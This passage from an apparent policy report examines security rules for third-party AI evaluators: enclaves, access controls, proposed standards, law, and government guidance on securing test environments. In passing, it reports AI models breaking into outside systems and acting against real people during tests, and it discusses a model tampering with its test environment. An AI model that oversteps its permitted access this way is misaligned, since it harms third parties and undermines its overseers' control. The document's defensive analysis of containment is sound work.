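Google's pilot avoided this difficulty by returning the responses to AVERI, whose staff judged them. This kept the questions secret from Google and the weights secret from AVERI, but AVERI still held the model's answers to questions about weapons and cyberattacks. If an evaluator tested an unreleased model this way with its safeguards off, a thief could still steal the most dangerous transcripts from the evaluator's office.

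Long cyber tests also involve activity that enclaves are designed to restrict. An agent may need to download tools, run other programs and exchange thousands of messages with a simulated network, and each new connection is another way for secrets to leak. Speed could also be a problem, since at the Cambridge prototype's 1.84 tokens a second, a model would need more than six days to write a million tokens.

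Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain a dangerous model. They suggest that if the model tampered with its test environment, the software's hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. However, the attestation they describe takes each hash as the software loads. To catch tampering later in the test, the enclave would have to keep checking the software while it ran.

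Deleting everything at the end would make such an incident harder to investigate. Anthropic discovered Claude Opus 4.6's January break-in seven months later because the transcripts still existed. The two sides could instead keep an encrypted copy and split the key so that neither could read it alone, but both could open it together if an outsider later reported a break-in.

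## What rules have been proposed for evaluators?

An evaluator's duty to protect what it learns comes mostly from its contracts, which are private. Since August 2025, several groups have proposed common rules. The four main proposals all came out before Anthropic disclosed the incidents at Irregular in July 2026, and are mostly about stopping a developer's secrets from leaking through its evaluator. Governments have since published guidance on a different problem: how to stop a model from escaping its test environment.

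### What developers ask for

The Frontier Model Forum, funded by its member developers, wants assessors to show "security readiness" before they receive privileged access. By this it means strict data handling, confidentiality agreements and strong access controls. It doesn't name a certificate or security level that would prove readiness, and it presents its report as a description of members' practices, not as a standard.

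Each developer therefore decides for itself whether an evaluator is secure enough. An evaluator with four clients may have to meet four sets of requirements. A developer that disliked an evaluator's findings could also claim to be concerned about the evaluator's security, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the concern was genuine.

### RUSI's controls

Hurel and colleagues are much more specific. To go with their matrix of risks, they list technical controls, which are built into the systems, procedural controls, which staff carry out, and contractual ones. These are the main examples:

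| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves; systems that block exports | Session logs; staff screening; policies for storing and keeping transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
| Capability reconstruction | Access limited to the agreed test | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Non-compete clauses; no logging of output for distillation |
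| Jailbreak | Fine-tuning only in an isolated area | Time limits; coordinated disclosure | Responsible-disclosure agreements |
| Weaponisation | Access that depends on clearance or the scope of the test | Vetting of the evaluator | Telling the developer about dangerous abilities within a set number of hours |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving | Training; plans for unexpected discoveries | Incident notification |
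| Credential compromise | Hardware security keys; minimal permissions | Training; monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access; breach notification |
| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular checks; offboarding | A fixed end date |

The developer is responsible for all seven technical boxes and one procedural box (capability reconstruction). The other 13 are joint responsibilities, so the evaluator is not solely responsible for any box.

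That is an odd result for a paper about the risks of giving evaluators access. The key that thieves took from METR in March was on a researcher's personal server. A developer can require a hardware key for logins to its own systems, but it can't see what an evaluator's staff have copied elsewhere. Only METR could have enforced a rule against storing the key there. Joint duties also tend to fail when neither side knows who should check, as with the open internet connection at Irregular.

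Some of the controls would have partly protected METR. If the stolen key had expired after a week, and the thief had used it at a steady rate, the loss would have been about $200,000 instead of $600,000. But the thief had also set up a way back into the server, and could have taken the replacement key too if the researcher had put it in the same place.

The table has no row for model manipulation, although the same paper treats the ability to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. It also has almost nothing about evaluators with several clients, apart from the non-compete clauses.

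Hurel and colleagues end with three "pillars" for future work. The first is a common vocabulary, so that "adequate access" means the same thing in different contracts and countries, and they suggest using Charnock and colleagues' three access levels. The second is shared practice on how to grant, secure, monitor and revoke access, and on how to respond when something goes wrong. The third is collecting data on which threats actually occur and which controls work, and using it to revise the matrix.

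The third pillar may be the most valuable, because nobody has published how often evaluators suffer breaches. The paper cites the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies coordinate against terrorist content, as a model for sharing such information. Evaluators' information would be more awkward to share, since a firm that reported its own near-misses might lose clients to one that did not.

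### Wider access and stronger protection

Two papers from January 2026 start from the opposite concern, that evaluators see too little to do their job well.

Charnock and colleagues think that a leak by an evaluator is unlikely and that other industries already have the tools to manage the risk. They suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and dividing duties so that no person controls a whole process. Evaluators who have passed personnel screening could read the most sensitive documents under escort in a room at the developer's premises. These measures take staff time, and the developer may have few people who know how to set them up. Standard terms would at least save both sides from negotiating every contract from scratch.

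Their levels also give a rough rule for when wider access is justified. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability would call for grey-box access. White-box access would be appropriate when a model's release depends on the evaluation's results, or when privacy-preserving tools are available.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something closer to a profession. Their auditors would examine the whole company, including its information security and its use of unreleased models, and would receive "deep, secure access" to non-public information. Only part of the audit team might see certain material, on site and under a restrictive agreement. Where even that was too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the auditors. (The auditors would then have to trust the summary, which seems a poor basis for checking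 a company's claims about AI.)

The paper also gives the clearest answer on who should check the evaluators. It recommends an accreditation programme with several tiers and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that inspects accounting firms. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. An evaluator that carelessly lost a client's transcripts would then risk losing its accreditation as well as that client's contract.

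Such a body would also have secrets. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen lists of audits the accounting board planned to inspect. A former employee of the board had brought some of the information to KPMG. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. The KPMG case suggests that the body's inspectors would need them too.

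Since then, evaluators have asked for even more access. In September 2026, more than 100 people, including staff of METR and SecureBio, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want these evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and full editorial control. Companies could remove material before publication, but only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons, such as security and intellectual property.

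None of the letter's five conditions requires evaluators to protect what they learn. The letter says its list isn't complete, and it was meant to tell companies what they owe evaluators. But an evaluator with the same access as an employee can expose the same secrets, so a developer could reasonably ask for a sixth condition requiring evaluators to protect them. The letter also refers to a fuller set of terms, the AEF-1 standard, which METR, SecureBio and the research nonprofit Transluce have begun to adopt.

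### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a binding rule. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the Code to show that they are meeting their legal obligations under the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote the Code as saying that outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". They interpret these phrases as black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively, but the Code doesn't define them.

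Developers that sign the Code commit to considering the security risks of giving evaluators deep access and to protecting the evaluation accordingly. These obligations then apply to the evaluator through its contract with the developer, but the developer answers to the European Commission.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and people involved in applying the Act must keep what they learn confidential. This duty probably doesn't apply to an evaluator that a developer hires for its own purposes.

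US state law follows the same pattern as the Code. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't set security rules for those third parties. California may go further. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that the state and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers were still learning about evaluators' work. Mandatory audits would give more people access to developers' secrets, whether or not the law required those secrets to be protected.

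Britain has no AI law that sets such duties either. UK data protection law applies to evaluators, and an organisation that loses personal data usually has to tell the regulator within 72 hours. US states have their own breach laws. But a transcript in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen contains no personal data. If someone stole it, the evaluator would have to tell the developer if their contract required it, and might have no legal duty to tell anyone else.

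### After the testing incidents

Government evaluators changed their own practice first. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its models acted against real people and organisations in July. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with this work, which AISI described as a first phase.

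Later that month three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people would call advanced AI, but the advice is practical:

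- Give an agent only the access its task requires, and tell it clearly what is off limits.
- Let it connect only to approved addresses where possible, through a gateway that somebody monitors.
- Use machines for a single test and then discard them, and stop agents from communicating in unintended ways.
- Assume that agents will often find and exploit any mistake in the setup.

A monitored gateway would probably have exposed Irregular's open connection early. The guidance also tells organisations to work with independent auditors and evaluators. After an incident, it tells them to preserve evidence, coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

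But it covers only "control incidents", which the agencies define as incidents in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks its operator's limits. The incidents at Irregular would probably count, but the theft of METR's key would not, because a person stole it.

In November the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which is specifically about cyber tests with risky features such as live credentials or disabled safeguards. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and emergency shutdowns that staff have tested. It also warns against relying only on prompts or built-in safeguards to contain a model. At Irregular, prompts alone did not keep models away from real systems.

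The companies' own promises have produced less public material. Four months after the first disclosure, Irregular doesn't appear to have published its white paper on safe testing. On August 4 OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests, how it expects evaluators to handle credentials, and when a test should stop. It also promised to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to improve shared practices. Both were due "in the coming weeks", but OpenAI didn't promise to publish the results of either.

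The network of government evaluators, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, would be an obvious body to host a joint international standard. The network finished its first best-practice document in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That was a week before Anthropic's disclosure, so the network could not draw on what happened at Irregular when writing it.

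### How the proposals compare

The table compares the main recommendations in each proposal. "Shared evidence" means rules for what an evaluator may do with information from one client that matters to another.

| Proposal | Who bears the duty | Who checks | Binding? | Insiders | Retention and deletion | Breach notice | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Evaluator, to satisfy the developer | Developer | No | Access controls and confidentiality | General data-handling rules | No | No |
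| Hurel and colleagues | Developer, or both | Mostly the developer | Only if in a contract | Screening, need-to-know | Yes, including destruction | Yes | No |
| Charnock and colleagues | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer | Only if in a contract | Screening, divided duties | Not a main recommendation | Event reports | Raises the risk, but has no specific rule |
| Brundage and colleagues | Developer and auditor | Accreditation body and "auditor of auditors" | Not yet | Cooling-off periods, limited teams | Not a main recommendation | Not a main recommendation | Not a main recommendation |
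| EU Code | Developers that sign | European Commission | Voluntary to sign, but tied to a binding law | Not spelled out for evaluators | Not spelled out for evaluators | Developers report serious incidents | Not spelled out for evaluators |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Whoever trains or tests the agent | Independent auditors and evaluators, if the organisation engages them | No | Concerned mainly with models | Keep evidence | Affected parties and government | Not one of the ten practices |

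The rules in the retention column conflict. Hurel and colleagues want contracts to require that data be destroyed, which leaves less to steal. The American agencies want organisations to keep evidence, and Anthropic needed old transcripts to discover, in August, that Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. A rule could serve both aims by requiring evaluators to keep old transcripts encrypted under a split key, as suggested earlier for enclaves, and to delete them after a fixed period. A six-month limit, though, would have erased the evidence of the January break-in before August.

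The last column is nearly empty, even though confidentiality between clients apparently delayed a full public account of the incidents at Irregular. In its own account, Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. Contracts could at least let an evaluator tell every client about a fault in its own test environment, without naming the other clients, and publish the full list after a set date.

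### Who wrote the proposals, and who paid

Google supported the RUSI project, although the paper states that its views aren't necessarily Google's. Developers have an interest in rules that let them judge their evaluators' security, and the paper mostly gives them that role. But it also assigns all the technical work to developers, which would be surprising if Google had simply written the table to suit itself.

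The other two papers came from research organisations. Charnock was at ERA Cambridge, and Brundage runs AVERI, the nonprofit that later took part in Google's double-blind test. Evaluators have interests too. Staff of METR and Apollo Research were among Brundage's 47 co-authors, and their employers could gain work if audits became normal. Two more co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI risks, and the paper recommends that governments require their AI suppliers to have explicit cover for such risks. (Being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim.)

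The four proposals are also not fully independent. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood co-wrote both of the January papers, and Hurel and colleagues thank five of Brundage's co-authors for their help. All four recommend need-to-know access, but that agreement comes partly from the same people.

### Could strict rules leave too few evaluators?

Much of the cost of meeting security rules is the same for a small firm as for a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that meeting a strict standard costs $2 million a year. That would be 5% of a $40 million budget but two-thirds of a $3 million one. METR, with $71 million in funding commitments over six months, could afford it, but a university group with two good biologists and a useful test probably could not.

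If leaks were all that mattered, a smaller field might be an improvement, and having no evaluators at all would be safest. In the earlier example, four overlapping evaluators, each with a 5% yearly risk of a breach, had an 18.5% chance of at least one breach in a year. If strict rules left only two evaluators and cut each one's risk to 2%, that chance would fall to about 4%. But more than half of the drop would come from having fewer evaluators, since two evaluators at the old 5% risk would already bring the chance down to just under 10%.

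With fewer evaluators, a dangerous ability is more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose each evaluator has a 60% chance of noticing a particular ability, independently of the others. Four evaluators would all miss it about 2.6% of the time, compared with 16% for two. In reality, evaluators use similar methods and tend to miss the same things, which makes the difference smaller. A developer would also find it harder to drop a careless evaluator if there were only one other to choose from.

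Strict rules for evaluators could reduce outside testing in Europe. The EU Code lets a developer go ahead without a suitably qualified evaluator if it searched early and couldn't find one, though it has to allow for the extra uncertainty. If fewer evaluators qualify, developers could use this exception more often.

The obvious remedy is to make the rules depend on how much sensitive knowledge an evaluator holds. A group that runs harmless questions through an ordinary API needs less protection than a team with employee-level access to four developers. Brundage and colleagues' tiered accreditation and RUSI's tiered access would both allow for this. The tiers would have to reflect the number of clients as well as the depth of access, since a firm with modest access to every developer may hold more sensitive knowledge than a firm with deep access to a single developer.

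Small groups could also rely on another organization's security by working on a developer's premises, running their tests in an enclave, or joining a larger evaluator as a subcontractor. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting for audits that need several kinds of expertise. It would let the two biologists keep working as evaluators, but it would also give the larger firm another supplier to monitor, and the Mercor breach began with a supplier.
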